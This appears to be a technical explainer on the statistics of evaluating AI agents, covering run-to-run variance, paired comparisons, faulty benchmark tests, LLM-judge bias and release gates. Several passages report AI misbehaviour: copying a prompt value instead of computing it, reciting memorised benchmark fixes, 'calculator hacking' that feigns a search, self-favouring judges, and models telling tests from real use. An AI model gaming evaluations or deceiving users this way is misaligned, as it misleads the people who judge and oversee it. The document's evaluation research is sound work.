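DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. They are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others never. On roughly 37% of tasks, five attempts would produce both successes and failures. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier, solving 63.5% on one attempt, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% on all five.

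The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. A programmer can let a coding agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests, so pass@5 fairly describes what the programmer gets. But a refund agent's first attempt moves real money. Customers with the same complaint should also get the same answer, and pass^k shows when they don't.

### More tasks or more runs

Statisticians divide the variance of a single result into two components. The between-task variance, B, measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. The within-task variance, W, is the average variance when the agent repeats the same task. A task the agent solves half the time contributes the most to W, and a task it always or never solves contributes nothing. For a mean over n tasks with m runs each,

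variance of the score = B/n + W/(nm)

The standard error is the square root of this. More tasks shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second. (The formula assumes that chance affects each attempt separately. An overloaded server that slows a whole run would add error that it leaves out.)

An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a variance of 0.16 on a single pass-or-fail result, which might split into B = 0.10 and W = 0.06. On 100 tasks run once each, the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. Running each task five times reduces it only to 3.3 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.2. Using the same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks reduces it to 1.8 points.

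An evaluator needs at least two runs per task to separate the variance within tasks from the variance between them. The ten-run data allow a rough estimate of both. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies an average within-task variance (W) of about 0.11. The total variance for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym was about 0.23, so differences between runs of the same task accounted for roughly half of it.

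Lowering the temperature to 0 can remove W but increase B by the same amount. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows this with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At the usual temperature, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets right the questions it used to get right more than half the time, and always misses the rest. W falls to 0 and B rises to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged. But the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated runs, which at the usual temperature could have removed up to two-thirds of it.

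### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The advice to prefer new tasks applies to one agent measured against a fixed standard, such as the retailer's 99%. It becomes weaker when the retailer asks whether a new version is better than the old one and gives both the same test refunds. Hard refunds lower both scores, so subtracting one result from the other, refund by refund, cancels much of the effect of difficulty. The variance of the difference between agents 1 and 2 is

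(B₁ + B₂ − 2C)/n + (W₁ + W₂)/(nm)

where C is the covariance, which is large when both agents find the same tasks hard. Chance variation between runs doesn't cancel, because each agent has its own.

Suppose both agents have the variances used above and their chances of success on the tasks have a correlation of 0.9. (The correlation is invented.) The between-task part then falls from 0.20 to 0.02, while the within-task part stays at 0.12. The standard errors, in points, are:

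| Design, for each agent | One agent's score | Difference, separate tasks | Difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Running each task five times reduces the error in a single score by about a sixth, but the error in the paired difference by over two-fifths. Using the same number of attempts on new tasks would still reduce the error slightly more. But someone has to write and check every new refund case, whereas another run needs only computing time, so repeating existing tasks is often the better choice.

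In comparisons covering more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings, Wang, a researcher at Meta, found that the noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions when the comparisons were paired. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was usually less than half the standard error from the answers. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or repetition. Pairing or repetition alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model in training. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the results of five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

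*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two agents on pass-or-fail tasks when each agent has been run once. The test ignores tasks on which both agents got the same result and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The refund agent's new version passed 92 of 100 cases, and the old one passed 90. If the new version fixed ten cases and broke eight, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 81% of the time. If it fixed two and broke none, the figure is 50%. To get below 5%, it would need to fix six cases if it broke none, or 13 if it broke four.

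Pairing works only if both agents face the same tasks. Jarmak describes one of her own designs in which one agent received an altered copy of the software and the other received the original. She treated the pairing as invalid even though the tasks had the same names. Resetting the retailer's order database before each attempt matters for the same reason. If the old version of the agent has already refunded an order, the new version faces a different problem.

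Jarmak also gives a small example in which one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 5.4 points over five tasks and led by 30 points on one of them. When she ran each configuration three times, the overall lead fell to 0.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.74. The 30-point lead, which had come from one unusually poor result for the weaker configuration, disappeared.

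### How many runs a comparison needs

A power calculation, done before the test, gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. If each agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of r runs has a standard error of σ√(2/r). At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that line 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Rearranging gives

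r ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, r is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Bjarnason and colleagues apply the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data:

| Run-to-run standard deviation | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
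| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Nine runs of 500 tasks for each of two agents come to 9,000 attempts, which would cost $45,000 to $135,000 at the $5 to $15 per attempt that *AgentAssay* assumes. A retailer shouldn't pay to detect a 2-point gain if it wouldn't switch versions for a gain that small.

The formula also treats σ as known. An estimate of 1.5 points from ten runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7, so a 2-point difference could require anywhere from 5 to 30 runs. Smaller pilots estimate σ much less precisely. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran their baselines three times to estimate the noise before crediting any cost saving, and Jarmak calls three repeats a workable minimum. Three runs will expose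 a lucky result like the 5.4-point lead, but the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate.

Nine runs can show only whether the agents differ on those 500 tasks, because the run-to-run standard deviation doesn't include the error from sampling the tasks. For tasks of this kind in general, the agents would have to differ by about 2.7 points for the same 9,000 attempts to detect the difference 80% of the time, given the between-task part of 0.02 from the paired example.

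### How much of the spread is real

An organisation that scores many agents also needs to know how far the scores separate good ones from bad ones. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between agents:

reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + error variance)

Suppose the true success rates of the retailer's candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each candidate takes its own test of 100 refunds, with a standard error of 4 points. The reliability is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, so almost two-thirds of the variance in the scores is error. Tests of 500 refunds would raise the reliability to 0.74. Reliability depends on the group of candidates as well as the test. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 100-refund test would have a reliability of 0.86, even though the standard error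 of each score would still be 4 points.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, estimated such a coefficient for agents doing scientific work. Their agents had to find and operate specialist models for four tasks:

- estimating the redshift of 20 galaxies from images
- answering 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy
- finding promoters, which are regions that control genes, among 613 DNA sequences
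- predicting the folded structure of 300 RNA sequences

The study varied five parts of the configuration: the information in the instructions, the use of written reasoning, the request to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. This gave 432 configurations. Each attempted every task five times, making 8,640 runs in total.

The main measure was how much of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model the agent closed. This measure doesn't apply to the astronomy questions, where the language model alone beats the specialist, so the overall estimate uses only the other three tasks. Among completed runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance, and the other 54% or so was run-to-run noise. A single run therefore had a reliability of 0.46. The average of five runs would have a reliability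 of about 0.81 by the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing.

The 54% noise share depends on which runs are counted. Over all completed runs it was about 61%, and Wiedmann and colleagues caution that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate. Across the four tasks, 19% of runs ran out of time and received no score. On RNA folding, 72% of the configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others, so many scores would change depending on whether unfinished runs were counted as failures or ignored. The configurations also ranged from very weak to strong, which raises the real variance and so lowers the noise share. A company choosing between two similar versions of one agent should expect noise to make up a larger share.

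The redshift task had the noisiest scores, but some of that noise was avoidable. When the instructions only named the right specialist model, about 84% of completed runs failed to beat a trivial answer. When the instructions contained a full recipe for the task, every completed run matched the specialist's score of 0.753, whatever the time limit. A retailer whose refund agent gives different answers to the same request may gain more from clearer refund instructions than from a longer test.

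## When the score measures the wrong thing

More tasks and runs shrink the random error in the refund agent's score, but not the systematic error. The tests may reject correct refunds, the LLM judge may approve wrong ones, or customers may send requests unlike those in the test.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems used in the ten-run experiment, has many faulty tests, even though it came from a clean-up in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 older problems to weed out the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

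In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that is not in the task description. In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read type hints, and the tests import a function called get_annotation. An agent that writes a working solution but gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features that are missing from the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The other seven have various faults.

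The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3 struggled with. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the true figure may be higher because the engineers didn't examine the other 362. If no agent could pass the 82, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The audit was also better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, since o3 would probably have solved the problems with lenient tests.

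OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice later in 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

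This time the audit also found lenient tests. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would pass an incomplete fix. The best model passes 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have passed lenient tests with incomplete fixes, guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score by assuming that the model failed every broken task.

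OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so a check by someone else is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports that an audit of the entire set found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. That range is lower than either of OpenAI's figures, but it leaves out the lenient tests.

### Wrong answers and wrong file names

An agent can also fail a task it has really solved because it saved the answer under the wrong file name. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, a study from the company Centific, developed a way to separate such cases from wrong answers. They sort the checks inside a grader into three kinds:

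- Critical checks protect the result, for instance by comparing a value with the reference answer.
- Process checks enforce a method, such as the use of a particular simulation program.
- Administrative checks concern packaging, such as a required label in a file.

The method then reruns the grader on the agent's saved output, and the most serious failed check determines the verdict. If the agent saved the right numbers as result.csv but the grader checked for results.csv, the method can mark the failure for an upgrade, but only if the prompt never specified the file name.

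The study applied this to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. It could regrade 97 of the tasks, and it upgraded none of the failures. Whenever packaging might have caused a failure, the values were also wrong.

Re-grading turned 36 of the 102 recorded passes into failures, but only 8 of about 215 recorded failures into passes. Some of the 36 may be errors in the re-grading, which relies on saved files. But an evaluator who checked only the failures, as developers naturally do when a score is lower than they hoped, would have missed all 36.

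Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether the agent had computed its answer, whether its claim of success was true, and whether five repeated runs gave the same result. In one clinical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks by giving a value that it was supposed to compute but that was already in the prompt. On 50 tasks that every agent repeated, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) satisfied all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did.

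Some of the other 65 and 104 passes may have been deserved. Ten of the 84 failed automatically because nobody could re-run the grader. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 changed between pass and fail over the five runs, which is random error. Language models also supplied some of the labels, although on Terminal-Bench 87% of the rejections came from checks that needed no model judgment.

### How well LLM judges detect faulty work

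Code can confirm that a refund reached the right account, but the retailer needs an LLM judge to decide whether the explanation follows from the refund policy. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) tested two LLM judges on a similar task. The researchers work for Protom, a consulting firm that uses the paper's release gate with its clients. Each judge scored the same 1,200 answers from RAGBench, a public collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved documents. The scores measured how closely the answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets, kept to those documents.

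The study reports the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen sound answer a higher score than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The cheap judge, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.603 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634), so it would rank the faulty answer higher in about four pairs out of ten. The stronger judge, gpt-4o, reached 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807). Nothing in the cheap judge's output revealed the problem, because it was always in the right format and came with plausible explanations.

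Even the stronger judge ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on the ExpertQA dataset. With only 100 answers per dataset, chance would spread the scores by about 0.15 even if the judge were equally good on all 12 datasets, so some of that gap is noise, though probably not all. Language models also produced the benchmark's labels, after being calibrated against human labels, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Both judges are old models, and a newer one may do better on refund explanations, but the retailer would have to test it on those to find out.

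Zeloni and colleagues require such a test in each new field before a judge's scores may affect a release. They ask for at least 100 cases, which two people label independently. They also require a new test whenever the judge model changes, because the supplier of a hosted model can change it without notice.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

When a judge only passes or fails each piece of work, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct work that it passes, and specificity is the share of faulty work that it fails. The score then comes out, on average, at

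observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the retailer's judge passes 95% of correct refunds and 30% of faulty ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.70. An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed 88.5% of the time, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 82% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. With these error rates, the judge overstates true success rates below about 86% and understates higher ones.

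The judge's errors cause the most trouble when the threshold is high. This judge would give an agent that never makes a mistake a score of 95%, so a threshold of 99% would reject every agent unless it had a lucky run on a short test. The retailer could lower the threshold to 94.35%, the score this judge would give an agent with a true rate of 99%. But an agent with a true rate of 97% would score only 1.3 points lower, and the retailer would need a longer test to tell the two apart.

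If the retailer knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first agent, this gives (0.885 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65, or 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes faulty work as often as correct work. No correction is possible when it is 0.

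In practice, the retailer has to estimate the two error rates by asking people to label a sample of refunds, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over n test cases, θ is the corrected rate, s₁ is the sensitivity and s₀ is the specificity. The people labelled m₁ pieces of work as correct and m₀ as faulty.

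Say the retailer tests the 90% agent on 1,000 refunds and has labels for 100 correct and 100 faulty ones. The standard error is 1.0 point for the raw score and 3.5 points for the corrected rate, so the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 83% to 97%. Even unlimited test refunds would only reduce that standard error to 3.1 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

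The mix of labels matters too. Most of this agent's work is correct, so a small error in the sensitivity distorts the score more than one in the specificity. Labelling 160 correct and 40 faulty refunds would reduce the 3.1 points to 2.6 for the same effort. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to find a good split.

### Judges that treat agents differently

The correction is much riskier when the retailer estimates the judge's error rates on one agent's work and applies them to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with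 a 95% interval far from zero.

The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was about 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's (0.38). Dividing by a small J magnified the error. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from each model's own labelled answers and gives a poor judge less weight. This put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal, the judges' error rates looked similar for both, yet the raw scores still put Gemma about 4 points behind.

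A judge's error rates may differ between agents partly because it favours its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges in a medical evaluation ranked their own answers with how other judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the other judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

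Evidence that judges favour other models from their own family is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, found such a preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen models. Coin tosses would produce nine or more out of 12 about 7% of the time. A judge may also rate models from its family highly because their work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that accounted for this by using tasks with checkable answers or adjusting for quality, and some still found a family bias.

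Judges don't always favour models from their own family. Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Gemma 3 well behind Qwen in biology. In the study by Sediqin and colleagues, the judge was GPT-5.5, and it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol more often than any other agent for giving answers without computing them. People checked all 49 of those verdicts by hand and confirmed them. Choosing a judge from another family is a sensible precaution for the retailer, but it doesn't replace a labelled sample of each agent's work.

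### Between the test and the real work

A test with perfect grading can still mislead if its tasks differ from the real ones. Suppose agent A handles 93% of tidy refund requests correctly and 87% of untidy ones, while agent B manages 96% and 64%. If real requests are half tidy and half untidy, their true success rates are 90% and 80%. But if nine test requests in ten are tidy, A scores 92.4% and B scores 92.8%. The retailer would promote the wrong agent, however many requests of this mix it tested. (Auditors in banking have ways of measuring how far a mix has changed.)

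Test tasks that a model saw in training cause a similar error. OpenAI looked for such tasks by having GPT-5 question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the fix. Reciting a fix shows that a model has seen the answer, but not how many points its memory adds to the score.

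An agent's memory of the software matters most when the tests are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called edit_only that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An equally skilled agent that had never seen the release notes would probably have failed. SWE-Bench Pro seemed less affected, but Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped it after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

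The deployed agent may also differ from the one tested. The supplier may have updated the model, or the live tools may respond differently from the test versions. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from replaying real conversations.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave once released. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The candidate model wrote the next reply, and an LLM judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same judge measured how often each kind occurred in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million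 conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The replays were good at predicting the direction of change. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, which covers only prohibited content. In 13 cases involving prohibited content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7.

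The replays were less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that replays would beat assuming no change from the previous model. The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, so the hypothesis failed. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate really changed, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't. The researchers had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes.

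The replays were least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the requests were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the software around them. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a separate system for generating replies, which they have since fixed. For a retailer, an accurate copy of the order system may therefore matter more than a perfect mix of requests.

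Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluation runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it, but being able to recognise one doesn't prove that it does.

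Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the test mustn't send real money or delete real files. In tests of coding agents inside OpenAI, a second language model simulated the tools. Another model was shown pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

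The retailer could replay last month's refund requests in the same way, against a copy of its order database. It should still have people check some of the results. Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, so the prediction and the outcome could agree perfectly even if both left out a fault that the judge can't detect. A replay of a million conversations is also unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

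### Which errors change the ranking

Whether a systematic error leads to a wrong decision depends on whether the retailer compares the agent with a fixed standard or with another agent. The table shows how several errors change the scores of two agents with true success rates of 90% and 80%. The figures are invented, except for the share of impossible tasks, which is roughly the minimum share of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified.

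| Error | Agent A (true rate 90%) | Agent B (true rate 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of tasks are impossible for everyone | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| The judge passes 95% of correct and 30% of faulty work from both | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| The judge is more lenient with B, passing 98% of its correct and 60% of its faulty work | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| The test has too many tidy requests | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| B saw 60% of the test tasks in training and passes all of those | 90.0% | 92.0% |

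A still scores higher than the other agent when some tasks are impossible, or when the judge makes mistakes but treats both agents alike. Both problems shrink the gap between the agents, so the retailer needs more tasks to detect it. A retailer that only wants to know which agent is better can tolerate these errors, but one that requires a score of 85% would reject A because the impossible tasks lower its score.

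The other three errors put B ahead, and a longer test would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong answer. These errors are most likely when the two agents use models from different suppliers, because the models differ in training data and in how closely they are related to the judge. People re-marking the test results by hand would discover that the judge was lenient, but they would miss the other two errors because B really did complete those test tasks correctly. The retailer can find those two only by trying both agents on recent customer requests that neither model could have seen.

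## How often a gate promotes or demotes the wrong agent

The retailer's agent also changes delivery addresses. Mistakes there are easy to correct, so the retailer requires a true success rate of only 95% before the clerk stops checking these changes. Its gate promotes an agent that gets at least 95 of 100 test tasks right. Even if the test tasks resemble the real ones and the grading is correct, chance alone leads to many wrong decisions, and judge error would add more.

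### Two error rates

Take a weaker agent with a true success rate of 92%, which should stay under supervision, and a better one with 97%, which deserves promotion. If the tasks are independent, an agent with true rate p passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 95 to 100

The weaker agent passes 18% of the time and the better one fails 8% of the time. The same formula gives the chance of passing at any other true rate:

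| True success rate | 90% | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 6% | 18% | 44% | 62% | 79% | 92% | 98% |

Manufacturers use this curve, called the operating characteristic curve, to decide whether to accept a batch of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a version in which an inspector samples n parts and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. The retailer's rule has n = 100 and c = 5. The chance of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) also use these terms.

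*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls agents, argues that anyone who reports one of these rates must also report the other. A gate that rejects every agent never makes a false promotion, but it is useless. The two rates also depend on which agents the retailer considers. An agent at 94% falls short of the standard but passes 44% of the time, and promoting it does much less harm than promoting one at 85%.

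### How common good candidates are

The 18% is the share of weaker agents that pass. The retailer probably cares more about the share of promoted agents that are weak, which also depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose one candidate in five is better. Of 100 candidates, about 18 of the 20 better ones pass, and about 14 of the 80 weaker ones do too, so about 44% of the promotions go to weaker agents.

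Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, writes the share of promotions that are right as

precision = 1 / (1 + Ω × q/σ)

Here Ω is the number of unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, q is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes, and σ is the chance that an acceptable one passes. With Ω = 4, q = 0.18 and σ = 0.92, the precision is 56%, so 44% of promotions are wrong. At the same pass rates, 16% of promotions would be wrong if half the candidates were acceptable, and 79% would be wrong if one in 20 were.

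Demotion reverses the problem, because most agents already in service should be good. Suppose the retailer applies the same test to a group in which nine agents in ten are good. The test wrongly demotes 8% of the good agents and rightly demotes 82% of the weak ones, but because there are so many more good agents, 47% of all demotions are wrong.

### Testing the same agent again

Suppose a developer whose agent has failed makes a small change that doesn't affect its true success rate, then submits it again. The weaker agent's chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts is

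1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 63%

If one in five candidates is the better kind and every candidate gets five attempts, the share of promotions that are wrong rises from 44% to about 72%. This assumes new test tasks for each attempt. Reusing the same 100 tasks makes the attempts more alike, which lowers the average chance of passing at least once, but the agent may then improve only on those tasks.

Repeated tests also harm good agents. If the retailer tests the better agent every month and demotes it whenever it scores below 95, the chance of at least one false demotion in a year is

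1 − (1 − 0.081)¹² ≈ 64%

In a scheme like Weber and Taneja's, software demotes an agent without waiting for a person, so each of these false alarms takes effect immediately.

One response is to require several passes. The weaker agent passes both of two independent tests only 3% of the time, while the better one does so 84% of the time. Pollanen's calculations show how much of this gain depends on independence. His main example has 100 flawed models for each good one. A flawed model passes any single test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time. The gate requires a pass on every test, and the aim is for 99% of the models it clears to be good.

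| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The correlation here is between hidden scores within each class of model, not between published percentages. When it is high, a flawed model that passes one test tends to pass the others, so each extra test catches few more flawed models but still rejects some good ones. With 20 independent tests, a more lenient rule that requires only 15 passes meets the 99% target and keeps almost every good model.

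Pollanen also imagines a team with 12 tests and 500 saved versions of a model, ten of which are good. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, a gate that requires all 12 passes has a precision of 94% and lets through 0.4 flawed versions on average. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the precision is 62% and 4.3 flawed versions get through on average. These figures are calculated, not measured on working gates, and the 94% applies to a typical cleared version rather than the one a team later picks as the best. But they are a good reason not to count a second run of the same address changes as a second test.

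### The AGO gate

When a new version is meant to replace an old one, the retailer needs the probability that it is worse. The AGO gate of Zeloni and colleagues, built for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, calculates this from a beta-binomial posterior for each version. This is a probability distribution for the version's true pass rate, given its results. The gate starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k passes in n cases, the distribution is

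p ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The gate does this separately for each category of case and combines the categories by weight. It then draws samples from the distributions of the old and new versions to estimate

ρ = P(p_new < p_old − δ)

The margin δ is the smallest fall that matters, 3 points by default. The gate blocks the new version if ρ is at least 0.8. Below that, it sends the version to a person if ρ reaches a review threshold, which is 0.5 in the "balanced" profile and 0.4 in the stricter "decision-grade" one. Otherwise it recommends promotion. A critical failure, such as leaked personal data, blocks the release regardless of ρ.

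Suppose the old address agent passed 95 of 100 cases, all in one category. If a new version passes 93, ρ is about 0.38 and both profiles promote it. If it passes 92, ρ is about 0.49, so the balanced profile promotes it and the stricter one requires a review. At 90 passes, ρ is 0.69 and both require a review. At 88, ρ is 0.83 and both block it.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the gate on synthetic data. They generated pass-or-fail results for an old version with pass rates of 90%, 85% and 80% in three categories, which made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the cases. The new version was 5 points worse, the same, or 5 points better in every category. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times at five test sizes. Their baseline was a naive gate that promotes the new version unless its observed pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's. The table shows how often the naive gate and the stricter AGO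 profile promoted the new version.

| Cases per version | Worse: naive | Worse: AGO | Unchanged: naive | Unchanged: AGO | Better: naive | Better: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 60.7% | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 76.6% | 70.0% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
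| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The stricter profile promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. It also raised more false alarms, blocking or sending to review 23.8% to 48.6% of the unchanged versions. At every test size, it sent more of the worse versions to review than it blocked. The simulation ends when a version is sent to review, so the promotion rates don't include worse versions that a reviewer would later approve.

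The balanced profile was hardly better than the naive gate. It promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions and 77.4% to 99.8% of the better ones, and it raised false alarms on 17.0% to 39.4% of the unchanged ones. The similarity to the naive gate is expected with a review threshold of 0.5. The distribution of the difference is roughly symmetrical around the observed difference, so ρ is below 0.5 when the observed fall is less than about 3 points, which is almost exactly the naive rule. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 means tolerating an observed fall of a little under 2 points in a 100-case test. A naive gate with a smaller margin would probably have given much of the same protection.

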